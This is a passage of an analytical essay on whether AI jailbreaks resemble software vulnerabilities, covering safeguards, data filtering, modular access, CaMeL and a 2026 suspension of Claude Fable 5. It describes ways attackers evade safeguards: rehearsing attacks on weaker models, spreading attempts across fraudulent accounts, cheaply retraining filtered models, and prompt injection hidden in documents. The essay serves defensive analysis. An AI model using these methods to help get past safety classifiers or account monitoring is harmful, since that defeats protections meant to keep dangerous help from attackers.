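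AI will probably make the best-maintained software safer, possibly after a few bad years. Organisations that patch slowly are in a worse position, because they depended on attackers' lack of time.

### The conditions

Insecure systems stayed usable while most of these conditions held, and people suffered serious harm where one failed. Whether each condition holds for AI misuse is a separate question.

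- Most attackers wanted money, so they gave up on attacks that cost more than they earned. Governments that wanted to spy or destroy did not.
- Attackers with the skill to exploit a flaw were scarce compared with the number of targets.
- Attackers could not cheaply tell which targets would pay.
- A typical loss was small, and someone could undo it by reversing a payment or restoring a backup. Deaths and leaked medical records are permanent.
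- Failures were mostly independent, so that one break-in did not lead to thousands of others. Shared software and shared suppliers weaken this condition.
- Defenders noticed attacks and could repair the flaw, and most users installed the repair before many attackers learned to use it.
- Police could identify and arrest enough criminals to deter others.
- Whoever could fix a system lost enough from its failure to bother. This condition often failed, and the others made up for it.

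## How far is a jailbreak like a software vulnerability?

The conditions that kept insecure software usable depend on the kind of flaw attackers exploit and on who can repair it. A jailbreak resembles an exploit because both make a system do something its developer tried to prevent, but they differ in ways that matter to attackers and defenders. The table compares ordinary software with a hosted model, which the company runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet.

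| | Flaw in ordinary software | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Exact, for memory errors | A matter of judgement | Attackers |
| Where the flaw is | Usually in a few lines of code | Somewhere in a trained model | Attackers |
| Where attackers practise | In private, on their own copy | On the company's servers | Defenders |
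| Who installs a repair | Each user, often late | The company, for everyone | Defenders |
| What time does | Flaws become rarer | A new model arrives every few months | Unclear |
| What attackers must break | Often one particular system | Any model good enough for the task | Attackers |

### Harmful help has no exact definition

A program that writes outside its own memory has made an error, whatever its user intended. Harmful help can't be defined without considering intent, because the same answer may serve a defender or an intruder. The US government's order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 is an example. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the alleged jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known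 vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak.

Outsiders can't tell who was right, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down and says the order gave no details. But the two sides apparently disagreed about whether a safeguard had failed at all, whereas programmers rarely disagree about whether a buffer overflow is a failure.

Better classifiers would only partly help. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safeguards don't have access to the real-world context of a request, so they refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang could both ask, in identical words, for the weak points in the hospital's network. The paper proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users.

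The lack of a definition also weakens reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe AI companies that listen to jailbreak reports but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are, choose their own timetable for improving safeguards, and don't promise to act.

### Repairing a trained model

Most software patches change only a few lines, but models are harder to repair, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Open Be Too Open?*. A little more training often leaves the weakness in place and sometimes teaches the model to hide it better. Retraining from scratch is more reliable but very expensive. Even that can't guarantee safe answers, because a model composes new text and may produce something harmful that wasn't in its training data.

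Earlier machine-learning systems had the same trouble. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a contest to protect image-recognition models against doctored pictures. The winning entry's accuracy on normal pictures fell from 79 to 62 per cent, its training used more than a billion additional images, and attackers could still fool it more than half the time. OpenAI noticed a bug in GPT-3 but decided that it didn't justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Lohn and Hoffman also thought attacks on machine learning were too unreliable to be of much practical use. That now looks wrong for language models, since AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks.

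Companies therefore often add a filter outside the model, which Quanta Magazine describes as much cheaper and easier, especially once the model is in use. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues argue that a filter has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, so the model may understand requests that the filter doesn't. Anthropic's probe should narrow that gap, because it works on numbers that the large model computes.

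### What a company gains by hosting the model

Someone writing a browser exploit can download the browser and test against it for months without anyone knowing, whereas every attempt to attack a hosted model goes through the company, which can record it and close the attacker's account.

The company can also change its safeguards for all users at once, which matters more for AI than for software. Zingg and colleagues point out that people who run vulnerable software are usually its victims, so they have a reason to install the repair. The victims of a jailbreak may never have used the model, and if users had to install the update themselves, it would be up to the attacker, who wants the flaw to stay.

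Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attacks. Anthropic says this policy causes real problems with customers.

### How many accounts does an attacker need?

In 2024, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* examined how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse if its models can be jailbroken. Banning accounts is part of the answer, and simple arithmetic shows how much bans can help.

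Suppose 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the company closes an account after 20 attempts. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *k* is the number of attempts per account, the attacker needs on average about

1/(*pk*) = 10,000/20 = 500 accounts

The number of accounts the attacker needs depends a good deal on luck. The chance of having succeeded is 63 per cent after 500 accounts and 95 per cent after about 1,500.

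The calculation assumes that the company notices every attempt. If it notices only half, each account lasts 40 attempts and the attacker needs 250 accounts. The company could instead ban people after 10 attempts, which doubles the number of accounts needed, but a toxicologist whose ordinary questions set off the classifier would lose access twice as fast.

Rehearsal weakens the defence much more, because an attacker can practise on an open-weight model, or on a competitor's model with weaker monitoring, and use only the most promising attempts on the real target.

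| Chance that an attempt works on the target | Average number of accounts | Accounts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (no rehearsal) | 500 | 1,498 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 2 |

Which row is realistic depends on how well attacks transfer between models. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which attacks developed with full access to one model also worked on others, sometimes unrelated ones. FAR.AI's results are more encouraging for defenders. None of the combinations of techniques that were universal against Grok 4.5 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so practising them on Grok would have helped little against either.

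Even 500 accounts may not be many. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. But the 24,000 accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, probably because most of their requests looked harmless individually. Requests for help with a weapon should be easier to spot.

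Using more accounts also raises the risk of being identified. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers through request metadata. If each account had an independent 1 per cent chance of identifying its user, someone with 500 accounts would have about a 99 per cent chance of being identified. That risk should deter a person planning a murder more than a company collecting training data.

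Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, convert such obstacles into time. Their hypothetical company pays testers to get past its safeguards and adds a delay to their times whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, which determines the length of that delay. If a user wants *r* answers, can use *Q* of them a day, and spends *E*(*r*) days getting past the safeguards, then

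*p*_safe(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_open(*r*/*Q*)

where *p*_open and *p*_safe are the chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards. For example, a novice who needs 200 answers and can use ten a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards. If evading them takes 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success only after 60 days, and some people will have given up by then. The company still has to estimate how many, which is largely guesswork.

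### When the weights are public

None of this arithmetic applies to an open-weight model, because attackers run it themselves, so the developer has no account to close and no record of failed attempts. Anyone can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* treats open release as a special case for this reason.

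Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. By then, testers at AISI, where Davies works, had broken every leading model they tried.

Publishing source code often makes software safer, because outsiders can find and repair its flaws. Zingg and colleagues doubt that published models benefit as much. Nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads code, and people who find a weakness have no simple way to repair it.

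Hosting a model restricts access to a dangerous ability only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, whereas in 2024 it had put the lag at about a year. The newer estimate is a year old and averages over many skills, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill may be longer. If the estimate is right, a closed model's safeguards mostly delay misuse by months.

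### Old code and new models

Software flaws become rarer as people find and fix them, although AI has complicated this. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that serious bugs more than a decade old are now found several times more often than before.

People have little time to find a model's flaws before a new model replaces it. At the rate Google assumed for flaws in its own code, people would find only 18 per cent of a program's flaws in its first six months, by which time an AI company may have released a new model. Each release also gives hobbyists something new to attack. Dark Reading's *Assume Breach When Building AI Apps*, an opinion piece, compares these hobbyists to gamers racing to finish a game in record time and claims that the hobbyists usually succeed within minutes.

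Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He credits engineering effort. Better general ability doesn't seem to be the cause, since it explained only about 10 per cent of the differences in robustness between models.

Much of that effort can carry over to later models. A classifier that reads only text could protect the next model too, and a company can reuse the classifier's artificial training examples. A probe needs refitting because a new model has different internal activations. Attackers can also reuse their techniques, so it is unclear whether replacing models often favours attackers or defenders.

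### The weakest adequate model

A spy who wants one dissident's messages has to break into that person's phone. Someone who wants instructions can ask any model that is able to give them. If *c*ₘ is the cost of jailbreaking model *m*, the cost of misuse is

the minimum of *c*ₘ over all models able to do the task

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how, when one model refuses, an attacker tries others until he gives up, attracts attention, or finds one that helps. Making the best-defended model harder to break therefore does not stop him while a model that is easier to break is good enough for his purpose. For instance, making Claude and GPT ten times harder to break would not protect Grok.

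Ordinary criminals also look for easy targets, but a company that improves its own software security protects itself. Anderson's incentive problem is stronger for AI safeguards because most of the benefit goes to strangers, who may still be harmed if attackers can use a competitor's weaker model.

The argument applies only when other models are able to do the same task. The strongest model may be the only one that can do a particular dangerous task, and its safeguards then matter a great deal until other models catch up.

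### Fraud, cyberattack and biological weapons

These differences affect some kinds of misuse much more than others. Fraud is the most similar to the conditions under which people lived with insecure computers. Fraudsters want money, most individual losses are limited, and banks can sometimes reverse a payment. AI mainly saves them labour. It can write convincing messages in any language and may help them pick victims worth targeting, which used to be a serious obstacle, but they still have to get the money out. Safeguards on the model can do little against fraud, because a request for a scam email may be indistinguishable from a request for a business letter. Davies found that harmful material took 10 minutes to extract outside biology and 5 hours in biology.

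GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* recommends measures that reduce or respond to harm wherever possible, because they interfere less with legitimate use. For fraud, that means better checks at banks and faster reimbursement. Losses may still rise a lot, but banks will notice and can adjust.

Cyberattacks fit less well. Ransomware gangs also want money, and victims with good backups can often recover, but AI is making skilled attackers more common and leaving less time to fix flaws. The same survey of AI and vulnerability research describes a flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, that three parties reported within six weeks in autumn 2026. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. Linux's maintainers now ask anyone who finds a bug with a language model to treat it as already public, presumably because someone else with the same tool could find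 it too.

Nobody knows how well the old mitigations will work against AI-based attackers, since the survey found no tests of them against such attackers. Most attacks will probably still do limited damage that victims can recover from, but a few could spread as NotPetya did or shut down hospitals. A company can't reliably tell from a request which kind of attack it is helping.

Biological weapons do not meet most of the conditions. People who want them are rarely after money, and an infectious agent spreads beyond its first victims. Nobody can reverse the deaths, and patching the model afterwards would not help the people already infected.

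Defenders would also learn very little from years without an attack. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1 per cent a year and each one killed a million people. Attacks would kill an average of 10,000 people a year, yet there would be a 74 per cent chance of 30 years without one. A company whose safeguards halved the risk and one whose safeguards did nothing would probably both get through those 30 years without an attack.

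The defender still has two advantages, since strict safeguards inconvenience few users here and a novice takes a long time to make a weapon. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a company that responded within a month would have acted in time. They chose the inputs as examples, and they warn that this argument is hard to make where a few requests or a quick act could do great harm. GovAI accepts that fairly blunt limits on what a model can do may be justified when the possible harm is severe.

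### Does machine learning behave like software at all?

Some alignment researchers reject the security comparison, and a long exchange in 2023 set out their reasons. Trained models tolerate changes that would break a program. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss in performance, or give a model several new skills by adding together the changes from separate rounds of training. Models often improve just by getting bigger. On this view, the field is unlike any other, and people with a security background bring the wrong intuitions to it.

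The critics' second reason is that the process that trains a model, unlike an attacker, doesn't look for ways to defeat the developer. In security, a defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Without such an adversary, a method that instils good values 99 per cent of the time would be close to a full solution. Arbital assumes an intelligent adversary from the start, which the critics think makes the problem look harder than it is. One reply was that a badly trained model could itself become the adversary. The critics accepted that, but expected good training to prevent it.

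Jailbreaks leave much less to dispute, because the same critics acknowledge that some users deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Their first reason still has some force as a warning against assuming that a model will fail or respond to repair the way a program does, and Zingg and her co-authors give similar warnings from within computer security. But Davies's finding that ability barely predicts resistance to jailbreaks gives little support to the hope that bigger models will also be more robust.

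### Other reference classes

Spam filtering may be a better comparison for frequent, minor misuse. Spam has no exact definition either, its senders adapt, and email providers update their filters for everyone at once. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, and people consider it a success even though some gets through. But spammers need volume, so blocking nearly all spam ruins their business, whereas someone seeking a weapon needs only one working jailbreak. Recipients also report the spam that filters miss, while a successful jailbreaker has no reason to report the jailbreak.

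Banks control payment fraud using context that a prompt lacks. A bank knows the customer's identity and history, can hold a suspicious payment while it checks, and budgets for some losses. AI companies can gain the first of these advantages by verifying users before giving them dual-use answers. The others mostly don't transfer, because a company can't take back an answer once someone has read it.

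Export control restricts the sale of sensitive goods and technology to certain countries or buyers. It was designed for dual-use items and for rare, severe harms, and is meant largely to delay access, with some smuggling expected. Governments already apply it to AI. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was about foreign nationals but cut off every customer, which shows how blunt export control can be. The resellers who supplied Claude to Chinese companies closely resemble the front companies that smuggle computer chips. Export control is least useful once a model's weights are public.

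The most discouraging comparison is with attacks on image-recognition models, which Carlini presented as a warning in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. These attacks are technically much closer to jailbreaks than memory corruption is, and after a decade defenders in that field had made far less progress than browser makers had. But researchers there usually gave attackers complete access to the model, so the field's record is a better guide to open-weight models than to hosted ones.

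## Could any change remove whole classes of AI misuse?

Defenders of image-recognition models never found an equivalent of memory-safe languages such as Rust. Rust worked because memory safety has a definition that doesn't depend on any particular attack, the compiler enforces it, and developers could easily adopt it in new code. Several proposals for language models aim for something comparable by controlling what a model learns, who may use its dangerous abilities, or which text can direct its actions. Some people also hope that classifiers around the model already remove whole classes of misuse.

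### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and mostly teaches the model to withhold that knowledge, so a jailbreak can still bring it out. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, and a prompt can't extract knowledge the model never acquired.

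In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filter used technical terms collected from papers on dual-use biology and set aside every document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then restore the harmless documents. They skipped this second check for most of the training, because they preferred to remove too much, and discarded about 8 per cent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

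They measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the standard set, so they kept only questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

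The team then attacked the models as someone with the published weights could, by training them further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard failed even when the extra training used only harmless encyclopedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

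Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. An added safeguard reduced this ability, but no combination of defences held up against further training combined with supplied documents. They point out that a person who can find the documents can also read them without the model. This is less reassuring for a stronger model, which could explain the documents and fill the gaps between them.

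The 305 million tokens are also a small obstacle, since the original training used about 1,800 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps of further training can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text.

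Maiwald's team, which includes researchers from AISI, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. When the team removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The team then trained the models on the missing sequences until they could predict those sequences as well as unfiltered models of the same size.

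| Parameters | Computing needed to recover (billion billion operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $13 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The costs are calculated for a high-end chip assumed to rent for $4 an hour and run at about a third of its top speed. They rise with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think they could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But if cost rose only in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one here would cost at most about $8,000 to restore.

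These prices exclude the data. Protein data is mostly public, but dangerous text may be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that making their fairly harmless test material cost more than $200,000, and they expect hazardous material to need scarcer expertise. If they are right, filtering makes the data the main thing to protect. But filtering out knowledge that anyone can download does very little to stop an attacker who has the weights.

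Researchers have found ways to make filtering stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent was about a 30th. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. With 1 billion parameters, it needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up as a model trained with the documents simply left out. Even twenty times Maiwald's highest figure is only about $1,600, so the improvement matters most where the text is scarce.

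Filtering comes close to the memory-safe languages on cost and enforcement, at least while the company keeps the weights private. It is weaker on definition. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of questions as their target rather than trying to define where dangerous biology begins. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has yet established which training text produces which ability.

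The method also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke, and O'Brien's team suspects a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. Hacking probably falls between the two. A developer could remove papers on exploits, but a model that programs well has learned much of what it needs to find flaws in programs.

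### Giving an ability to some users and not others

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers. Verified access is meant to avoid this by giving dangerous abilities only to people the company has checked.

Anthropic explains the need for it in its account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the model it sells to everyone. It trained the classifiers to sort requests into four groups. They should always block help that mostly benefits attackers, such as writing ransomware, and allow plainly defensive work, such as fixing a known flaw. Between these are low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and high-risk ones, such as writing an exploit or breaking into a network to test it. Security professionals do the high-risk work every day, but Anthropic blocks it for everyone on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

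Anthropic had already restricted a whole model, Mythos Preview, in this way through Project Glasswing. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of their staff. Verified users get fewer refusals when they do security work.

Anthropic distinguishes a legitimate test from a crime by who is doing the work and under what authority. Verifying a user's identity establishes only the first. A licensed tester with a clean record can still attack a network whose owner never gave permission. An AI company could also ask for evidence about the target, much as the bodies that issue website certificates make applicants prove that they control the address. But this wouldn't help with widely distributed software. Someone looking for a flaw in a browser can install the browser on their own computer,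 prove that they own the computer, and later use the exploit on other people.

Any check will shut out some people who should pass. Large security firms can easily show who they are and what they do, but a student, a freelance researcher or the unpaid maintainer of a small program may have no employer to vouch for them. Verification services also cover some countries better than others. Shutting out maintainers would be a serious loss, because much of the world's software depends on code they look after in their spare time.

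Access can also leak through a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a customer who resells it. Suppose that each verified user has an independent chance *q* of leaking access in a year. Among *n* users, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 100 users, 63 per cent with 1,000 and almost 100 per cent with 10,000. Leaks are therefore likely in a programme large enough to serve the world's defenders. They are less serious than a leak of the weights, because the company can close the account and knows who was supposed to be using it. Verified access limits how many people can misuse an ability and for how long, but the company still needs monitoring to catch the misuse that remains.

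### One model with removable abilities

If every user talks to the same model and a classifier decides who gets answers to dangerous requests, an unverified user can still try to get one with a jailbreak. A company could close this gap by giving unverified users a model that lacks the ability to answer such requests. Training a separate model for each group of users would be far too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get several models from one training run.

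In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the main part of the model. A text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the main part, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. A company can then switch the module on for a virologist and leave it out for everyone else.

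Roland's team trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, which stood in for a company's private code. With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that subject as one that had never seen documents on it, and nearly as well as an ordinary model on everything else. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations after a single training run. The method also worked far better than filtering when many of the documents had no label, as is usual for text from the internet.

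The experiments went up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between models with and without a module widened with size. To test whether the ability was really gone, Roland's team trained the reduced models on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. The team concedes that an attacker with much more text would recover part of the ability. That risk matters less for a hosted model, because users can't change its parameters unless the company lets them.

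Making an ability removable can also weaken it for the people who are allowed to use it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the setting that removed biology most cleanly left even the complete model poor at biology. A looser setting removed the knowledge less thoroughly, and the complete model still performed on biology as if it had been trained with 30 per cent less computing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement based on a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use documents it is given. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a specialised library only when a trusted user is asking.

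Removable abilities satisfy the three conditions better than anything else proposed against jailbreaks. A module is either present or absent, no prompt can restore one that has been removed, and building a model this way takes little extra training. But nobody has published a test on a model as large as the leading commercial ones. Hacking is again the hard case, because taking out a module can remove specialist knowledge but not the general programming skill that paying customers want.

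### Keeping instructions apart from data

Williams-King and colleagues recommend a strict boundary between instructions and data, like the one that memory-safe languages helped to create. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published the best-developed attempt, CaMeL, in 2025. It protects an AI agent, a model that can act for its user by sending emails or changing files.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to the club's treasurer, whose address appears somewhere in the minutes. An ordinary agent reads the minutes and then decides what to do next, so a sentence that an outsider has hidden in them can change its plans. CaMeL handles the request differently:

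1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the minutes, extracts the treasurer's address and sends the email.
2. A restricted interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. The privileged model never sees the contents of the minutes.
3. A quarantined model reads the minutes to find the address. It has no tools, and can only return a value of the expected kind, here an email address.
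4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. The labels stay attached when the program combines or copies values.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules. It might refuse, for example, to send a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source, or ask the user first.

A hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements can't change the plan, because the plan existed before any model read the minutes. An attacker could still plant a false address, which is why CaMeL needs the labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox lets an agent send email at all, it can't tell a proper message from one that sends private data to a stranger.

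On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, Debenedetti's team reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with provable security, against 84 per cent for an agent without it. Seven percentage points is a small loss for a guarantee, though some users would notice. Other drawbacks may matter more. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, and someone has to write the rules for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that the system's programs use a subset of Python that is too flexible to allow strong guarantees about where information flows. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the rules apply to each moment separately, so a series of permitted steps could still be harmful together.

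In warning against the comparison with SQL injection, David C explained why we shouldn't expect a fix inside the model. A database can receive commands and data through separate channels, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. Training it to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, imposes a distinction that the model doesn't have built in. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old kind of flaw in which an attacker gets a privileged program to misuse its privileges.

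He still thinks design can help, and he cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major works on it. He also passes on a simpler rule, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent would then lose access to sensitive tools while reading email from strangers. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a bad use for a language model. The comparison with SQL injection therefore fails for the model but partly holds for the software around it. CaMeL puts the missing boundary in the interpreter, where it keeps working even when the quarantined model is fooled.

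None of this helps against misuse by the user. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user asks for malware, the interpreter will carry out a plan to produce it. CaMeL may prevent many agent hijackings, much as memory-safe languages prevented many buffer overflows, but it does this by separating the user's instructions from other people's text. That separation doesn't stop jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user.

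### Is a classifier a sandbox or a virus scanner?

Companies currently rely most on classifiers outside the model, which have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find. An attacker who persuades the model to comply still has to get the answer past the classifiers, just as an attacker who controlled Chrome's sandboxed rendering engine still had to get past the browser kernel.

But Chrome's kernel and a classifier make decisions differently. The kernel applies fixed rules to a few kinds of request, such as whether a process may open a file, without having to determine whether a web page is malicious. A classifier has to work out what a text means and whether the answer would be dangerous. Virus scanners have the same task, so Cohen's objection also applies to classifiers.

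Classifiers also fail the way scanners do. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested general-purpose classifiers on dangerous biology prompts. One caught only 50.9 per cent of them, and another caught 84.5 per cent but blocked 11.3 per cent of harmless requests. A specialised classifier did much better, but it caught only 80 per cent once the testers removed telltale words, and a general model trained for the same task fell to 54 per cent. Scanners that relied on fixed signatures had the same weakness when virus writers changed a few bytes. The classifiers in the paper are small and public. Anthropic's have performed far better under much heavier attack, but they make the same kind of error.

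Unlike a sandbox, every classifier has a setting that trades missed attacks against false alarms. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the "safety margin", to be sure of catching similar dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a security request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

A company could widen its safety margin until it blocked every detailed request about dangerous viruses from unverified users. Its classifier would then only have to recognise the subject, which is easier to define than the user's purpose. This would work more like an app store, which refuses any app it hasn't approved. Few people would miss detailed answers about virology, but the same rule for computer code would block much of programmers' ordinary work.

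A classifier is best understood as a virus scanner placed where a sandbox would be. It is better than the scanners antivirus companies had, because attackers can't practise on a private copy and an update reaches every user at once. It should still improve steadily but fail regularly, as virus scanners have, and its developers will probably need to keep working on it indefinitely. Limits on what the model can do, such as leaving out a module or capping the refunds an agent can give, are closer to a real sandbox.

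### Can anyone specify harm?

A sceptic can argue that AI misuse will never have a counterpart to memory safety, because nobody can write down what counts as harm. Anthropic gives a supporting example. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. A model that found the flaw before then would have given an attacker a powerful weapon, but finding it now gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects it. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the harm depends on circumstances outside the model, whereas a memory error is an error regardless of when it occurs.

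Williams-King and colleagues accept this difficulty and point to research on systems that would estimate the probability of harm and act cautiously when it might be high. Such an estimate could make a system safer on average, but it is still a judgement that an attacker can try to distort.

A defence doesn't have to define harm. It can rely on facts a developer can check, such as whether a model was trained on certain documents, whether a user has access to the virology module, or whether a value came from a stranger's email. Memory safety doesn't define harm either, but it removed a class of attacks because so many attacks needed a memory error.

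The reply works only for kinds of misuse that need something a developer can withhold. Biological weapons are the most promising case, since they require specialised knowledge that few users want. Cyberattacks draw on skills that programmers use routinely, so developers can restrict access to the most dangerous tasks, but removing the skills altogether would make the model much less useful to programmers. Fraud needs little more than fluent writing, and no one would buy a model that couldn't write fluently.

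Companies replace their models every few months, so a new training method could reach most users far sooner than Rust spread through Android. But attackers can switch to any model that is good enough, so leaving virology out of one model's training data protects the public only if the other capable models lack it too. Filtering training data is cheap enough for many developers to adopt, and several large ones reported doing some of it in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had disclosed precisely what it removed or how it had checked the result, so outsiders couldn't tell which models lacked which knowledge.

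## Should a safeguard be judged by a single jailbreak?

Outsiders can rarely tell what a model knows, so they mostly judge its safeguards by whether anyone gets past them. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, in response to a single report that someone had bypassed its safeguards. Nobody could use the model for nearly three weeks.

### Launch, suspension and return

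Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to selected partners. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes sensitive questions about cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the public.

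Within days a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A report by Amazon researchers had much greater consequences. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on 12 June that his researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took part in the talks and that President Trump approved the decision.

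The order reached Anthropic that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, Techzine reports. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one person calling it "a de-facto licensing regime". The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to DW.

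On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says these include giving officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, telling them about serious jailbreaks, and supplying staff and computing for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

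### The government's case and Anthropic's

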